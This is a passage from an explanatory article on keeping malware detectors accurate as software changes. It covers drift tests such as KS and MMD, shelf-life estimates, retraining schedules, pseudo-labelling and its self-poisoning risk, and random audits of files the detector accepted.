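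The static detector and the rules missed different files. The static detector gave a malicious file from a new family, fynloski, a score of only 0.36, but the rules caught it because it behaved like three older families. The detector's confidence that the file was harmless was 0.64, so a referral cut-off of 0.9 would also have flagged it. Most of the malware that the rules missed had short, uninformative reports, including some from programs that had crashed.

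Trident can miss packed malware that looks harmless to the static detector and does nothing in the sandbox, because the two verdicts agree and Trident accepts the file without querying Gemini. Saul and colleagues don't report results for packed files, so how often this happens is unknown.

The table also describes a system that runs every file in a sandbox. A company that ran only its referred files would have a harder mix of files to classify, and malware that the static detector confidently classified as harmless would never reach the rules. The harmless files were also a selected group, because only 53% of those in BODMAS had usable reports, compared with 87% of the malicious ones.

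The BODMAS files might also have been in Gemini's training data. To check this, the researchers collected malware first seen in 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview wrote rules from 4,307 of these files, and the rules caught 93.9% of another 589. That is close to the 94.2% on BODMAS, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the TPR. The check included no new harmless files, so it could not measure false alarms.

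### A plan for ordering the queue

*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (November 2026) deals with the order in which investigators should examine files. It presents a design and a test plan but has no results yet. It will compare two models, LightGBM and a multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network). Neither is a language model, and the system never runs a file.

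The system gives each file a calibrated probability of being malicious, which sets its place in the week's queue, and lists the features that most affected that probability. It maps these features to known malware techniques and compares them with the techniques that capa, a static analysis tool, found in the same file. If the two lists contain 4 and 5 techniques and share 3, the consistency score is 2 × 3/(4 + 5) = 0.67. For a packed file, a high consistency score may mean only that both lists describe the wrapper.

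A fourth component uses conformal evaluation to flag unfamiliar files. The flag does not change a file's place in the queue, so a file that the model classifies as harmless with high confidence stays near the bottom even when flagged. Confident errors are also unlikely to be flagged, because the strangeness measure comes from the model's own score. To find these errors, investigators would need a second queue ordered by something other than that score.

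The plan is to train the detector on 2.34 million files from 52 weeks of EMBER2024 and test it on 540,000 from the next 12 weeks. One measure is the share of a week's queue that investigators must examine to find 90% of the malware. This share depends heavily on how common malware is. Half of each week's 45,000 test files are malicious, so even a perfect ranking would require examining 45% of them. With 55 harmless files for every malicious one, a perfect ranking would require examining 1.6%.

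### Watching the stream without labels

Labels arrive late, so an operator may first want to know whether the incoming files have changed at all. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test checks one feature at a time. For every value v, it compares the share of old files at or below v with the share of new files at or below v, and reports the largest gap:

D = max over v of |F_old(v) − F_new(v)|.

Suppose five old files have maximum section entropies of 5.8, 6.1, 6.3, 6.5 and 7.2, and five new ones have 6.2, 7.1, 7.6, 7.8 and 7.9. Four of the old files are at or below 6.5 but only one of the new ones is, so the gap at 6.5 is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. No other value gives a larger gap, so D is 0.6. With so few files, a gap this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

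With many files, by contrast, harmless changes would trigger an alarm almost every week, because at the usual 5% significance level two weeks of 45,000 files each differ "significantly" if D exceeds about 0.009. Testing all 2,568 features of EMBER2024 at that level would make this worse, producing about 128 alarms a week even if nothing had changed. An operator should set a minimum size for D based on ordinary past weeks, and either correct for the number of tests or combine them. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) averages D over all the features it uses.

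Testing each feature separately cannot detect a change in how features occur together. Suppose half of last month's files were both packed and signed, and the other half were neither. This month, half are packed but unsigned, and the other half are signed but not packed. Each feature still occurs in half of the files, so D is 0 for both, although packed, unsigned files have gone from none to half of the total.

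Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this. It gives each pair of files a similarity between 0 and 1, then checks whether files from the same period are more alike, on average, than files from different periods:

MMD² = average similarity among old files + average similarity among new files − 2 × average similarity between old and new files.

A common similarity measure is e^(−d²/σ), where d is the distance between two files' features and σ is a scale. In the example, suppose each feature is coded as 0 or 1 and σ is 1. Within a month, half of all pairs are identical, with a similarity of 1, and half differ in both features, with a similarity of e⁻² = 0.135, so the average is 0.568. Every old file differs from every new one in exactly one feature, so the average similarity between the months is e⁻¹ = 0.368. MMD² is 0.568 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.40, compared with 0 if the months were the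 same.

To see whether an MMD value could be due to chance, the operator pools the files, divides them at random into two groups, recalculates MMD, and repeats this many times. If 8 of 1,000 random divisions give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.008. Calculating MMD on two full weeks of EMBER2024 would involve about four billion pairs of files, so operators usually have to use samples.

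Like the domain classifier described earlier, both methods measure change rather than harm. They also can barely detect changes in malware when malware is rare. If one file in a thousand is malicious and every malicious file switches to a new packer, D can rise by at most 0.001 for any feature, far below the 0.009 needed for significance with 45,000 files a week. An alarm on the whole stream will therefore nearly always reflect a change in harmless software. Testing a narrower group, such as unsigned files from outside the company, raises the share of malware and gives the operator a better chance of detecting a change in it.

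Even measures built for malware only loosely track changes in a detector's accuracy. Kalný and colleagues divided EMBER2024 into two-month periods, trained small decision trees on each, and measured how much the trees' rules changed. For trees that separated one malware family from harmless files, the best measure had an average correlation of −0.22 with the next period's change in accuracy. The correlation was 0.8 for one family and −0.85 for another. In a separate task, telling two malware families apart, Transcendent's rejection rate had an average correlation of 0.23. These correlations come from few periods and are imprecise, but none would justify retraining a detector because of an alarm alone.

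### Estimating a detector's shelf life

Historical data can show how quickly a detector is likely to deteriorate. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND report for the US Air Force, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) recommend dividing a dataset into time segments and testing how performance changes between them. This gives a "data decay rate", from which an organisation can estimate a shelf life, the time until the system needs complete retraining. They recommend the KS test as an additional check. They also note that if only recent data are useful, there is less to train on, which limits how good the detector can be.

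A simple way to estimate a detector's shelf life is to train it on an early segment of the data, test it on each later one, and note when the miss rate passes a limit. Combining the monthly miss rates of Saul and colleagues' static detector on known and new malware families gives 5.2% in the first test month and 5.0% in the ninth, then 10.3%, 14.8% and 17.1% in the last three. If the company tolerates a miss rate of at most 10%, this detector's shelf life would be nine months.

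The same figures show that extrapolating is risky. A line fitted to the first nine months is almost flat, so it would not have predicted what came next. A developer should repeat the calculation from several starting dates and plan around the shortest shelf life. Even that estimate accounts only for the kinds of change that occurred in the past.

### Retraining on an alarm or on a schedule

If shift alarms accurately signal when a detector needs retraining, an organisation can retrain less often than on a fixed schedule. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, tested this in August 2026 on 23,190 malicious Android applications. They sorted the applications in each of five malware families by date, divided them into batches of 50, and trained a multilayer perceptron, a random forest, a support vector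 machine and XGBoost to tell one family from another.

They compared no retraining, retraining on every batch, and retraining only after an alarm. The alarms came from MMD, from a clustering method, or from a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region that contains most of a batch and raises an alarm when the share of applications outside it changes. For the multilayer perceptron, with typical alarm settings, the results were these:

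| Retraining | Accuracy | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | all |
| After an MMD alarm | 93.8% | 69% |
| After a clustering alarm | 94.8% | 58% |
| After a one-class alarm | 94.9% | 65% |
| Every batch | 96.7% | none |

The savings are large, but the error rate was 5.1% with one-class alarms, compared with 3.3% when retraining on every batch.

Berruz Chungata and colleagues did not compare retraining after alarms with retraining on every third batch, which would also avoid about two thirds of the work. That comparison matters most for choosing a policy. The alarms may have come at good moments, or any occasional retraining might have done as well.

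Other design choices limit what a company can conclude from these numbers. The applications were all malicious, so the study did not measure false alarms on harmless software or missed malware. The researchers tuned the models on the test files, which they describe as giving an upper limit on performance. They also used test accuracy to select the typical alarm settings. Each retrained model learned from 30 applications in a batch and was tested on the other 20, which assumes that labels arrive at once.

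Until someone compares alarm-triggered retraining with equally frequent scheduled retraining, it is safer to retrain the detector at intervals shorter than its estimated shelf life and use alarms to decide when to label extra files early.

### Where the new labels come from

The most direct way to update a detector is to add the referred files, once labeled, to its training data. *ADAPT* measures how much the choice of files matters, using XGBoost and 50 new labels a month on two Android collections. With labels for randomly chosen applications, the detector missed 47.7% of the malware in one collection and 24.2% in the other. With labels for the applications it was least confident about, it missed 29.0% and 15.8%. The choice may matter less for Windows files, since Saul and colleagues report that random selection worked about as well as more complex methods in the BODMAS study.

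Retraining on labels from packed files can also create blind spots elsewhere, as Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026) warns.

Pseudo-labelling avoids waiting for analysts by treating the detector's own confident verdicts as labels. Each month, ADAPT works as follows:

1. It labels a file only if the detector's confidence exceeds a cut-off, with separate cut-offs for the two classes. On one Android collection, the starting values were between 0.96 and 0.98 for harmless files but between 0.63 and 0.70 for malicious ones, because malware changes faster and would otherwise rarely qualify.
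2. It moves each cut-off towards the average confidence of that month's verdicts in the class. If the malware cut-off is 0.70, the average is 0.80 and the two count equally, the new cut-off is 0.75.
3. It creates extra training examples by replacing some of a file's features with values from other files of the same class, and keeps an example only if the current model still gives it the same label.
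4. It also blends pairs of examples and their labels, which makes the model less overconfident.
5. It retrains on the original labelled files together with all the new examples.

The table compares XGBoost without updates, with ADAPT, and with monthly retraining on the true labels of every file:

| Collection | Misses, no updates | Misses, ADAPT | Misses, true labels | FPR, no updates | FPR, ADAPT |
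|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, Drebin features | 65.6% | 56.6% | 41.2% | 0.66% | 0.24% |
| Android, APIGraph | 42.7% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 0.97% | 2.26% |
| Windows, BODMAS | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.30% | 0.24% |
| Windows, EMBER | 11.4% | 8.7% | 10.1% | 3.58% | 4.45% |
| PDF files | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.14% | 0.10% |

ADAPT reduced misses on all five collections, although on two of them it also raised more false alarms. It beat true labels on EMBER probably because the comparison model lacked the extra and blended examples. The gain over no updates was smallest, relative to the misses, on the Drebin collection, where the detector was wrong most often and its own verdicts were the least reliable teachers. (The 50-label experiment used separately tuned models, so its miss rates are not comparable with those in the table.)

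Pseudo-labels can also supplement analysts' labels. Adding them to the 50 least confident cases reduced misses from 29.0% to 27.8% on the first Android collection and from 15.8% to 9.6% on the second, where the FPR rose from 0.36% to 0.79%.

Labels are also scarce for network detectors. Alalawi needed labelled records from the shifted traffic to repair a detector's confidence. In *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025) try to adapt a detector without such labels. Their detector is an autoencoder trained to give normal records similar representations and attacks different ones. The encoder and decoder can each label new traffic, and the system uses whichever separated the two classes better in training. When a statistical test finds a shift, the system selects a small set of old and new records and trains a copy of the model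 on them. A penalty keeps the similarities the copy computes between records close to the original's, so that it can still detect older attacks.

The researchers trained it on 2007 traffic from Kyoto University, adapted it to traffic from 2011, and tested it on traffic from 2011 to 2014. In a second test, they moved from a 2017 benchmark to a 2019 one. They report F1 gains of up to 11.72% over OWAD and up to 7.42% over SSF, two earlier methods.

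The second test is weak evidence about real networks. The 2019 data contained so few normal records that the researchers generated more from them, making 98% of the normal records artificial. They did this before splitting the data into adaptation and test sets, so artificial test records may closely resemble records used to adapt the model.

### When a detector learns its own mistakes

Pseudo-labelling assumes that confident verdicts are nearly always right, but silent failures are confident verdicts that are wrong. Suppose 100 files arrive in a month from a new packer that hides their contents, and 60 are malicious. The detector gives every file a 0.98 probability of being harmless. If the cut-off for labelling a file harmless is 0.97, all 100 enter the training data as harmless.

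Retraining then teaches the detector to treat the packer itself as a sign of harmless software. Next month's files from that packer score below 0.02, although there is no new evidence that they are harmless. The referral rule becomes even less likely to select them, and the next round adds more wrong labels. If the developer measures performance against the pseudo-labels, the detector appears to make no errors on these files, because the labels are copies of its own verdicts.

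A few corrections may not be enough to stop this. If analysts find 5 of the 60 malicious files, 95 of the 100 files are still labelled harmless in the training data. The detector learns that 5% of files with this packer are malicious, when the true figure is 60%.

Researchers call this self-poisoning, and some self-training methods in the *ADAPT* experiments did far worse than a detector that never changed. One had an FPR of 91.8% on EMBER, and another 19.3% on PDF files. ADAPT reduces the risk by using blended examples and requiring high confidence to label a file harmless, but errors made with confidence above that cut-off still get through.

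A developer who uses pseudo-labels should keep them out of every test and calibration set, and replace them when real labels arrive. The developer should not add files from an unfamiliar packer to the training data as harmless until unpacking, a sandbox run or an analyst has supplied independent evidence. Keeping the previous version of the detector lets the developer undo a bad update.

### Auditing accepted files

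Retraining only on analysts' labels prevents the detector from learning from its own verdicts. But if analysts label only referred files, they will miss silent failures, which are malicious files the detector accepted as harmless. To find them, the organisation has to examine a random sample of accepted files, chosen without regard to the detector's confidence.

If a share m of these files is malicious, an analyst has to examine 1/m of them on average to find one. This is the share of accepted files that are malicious, which is much smaller than the share of malware that the detector misses. The chance of finding at least one in n random files is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ, so a 95% chance requires about 3/m files:

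| Malicious share of accepted files | Files per miss found, on average | Files for a 95% chance of finding one | Days for a 95% chance, at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 15 |
| 0.2% | 500 | 1,497 | 75 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,498 |

The second row describes the company with 40 missed files among 20,000 a day. If it reserves 20 of its 80 daily examinations for the audit, it finds a missed file about once every 25 days.

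If an audit of 3,000 random files finds no misses, the company can be 95% confident that the malicious share is below about 0.1%. At 20,000 files a day, that could still mean up to about 20 missed files daily.

The company can find misses sooner by sampling some groups of files more heavily than others. Suppose that 2,000 of its daily files come from unrecognised packers and contain 32 of the 40 misses. If 15 of the 20 audited files come from this group and 5 from the other 18,000, the company finds a miss about every four days. To estimate the total number of misses, it has to weight the results, because each audited file from the first group represents about 133 files and each one from the second represents 3,600. The company should keep auditing the second group because its belief about where the misses are may be wrong.

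These figures assume that the examination always recognises malware. If it recognises only 80%, the company in the second row must examine 625 files per miss found instead of 500, and its estimate of the malicious share is a fifth too low. A sandbox may also overlook the same malware every time, and auditing more files would not fix this. Some of the sample should therefore be unpacked, inspected in memory and reviewed by an analyst, even when the sandbox report looks harmless.
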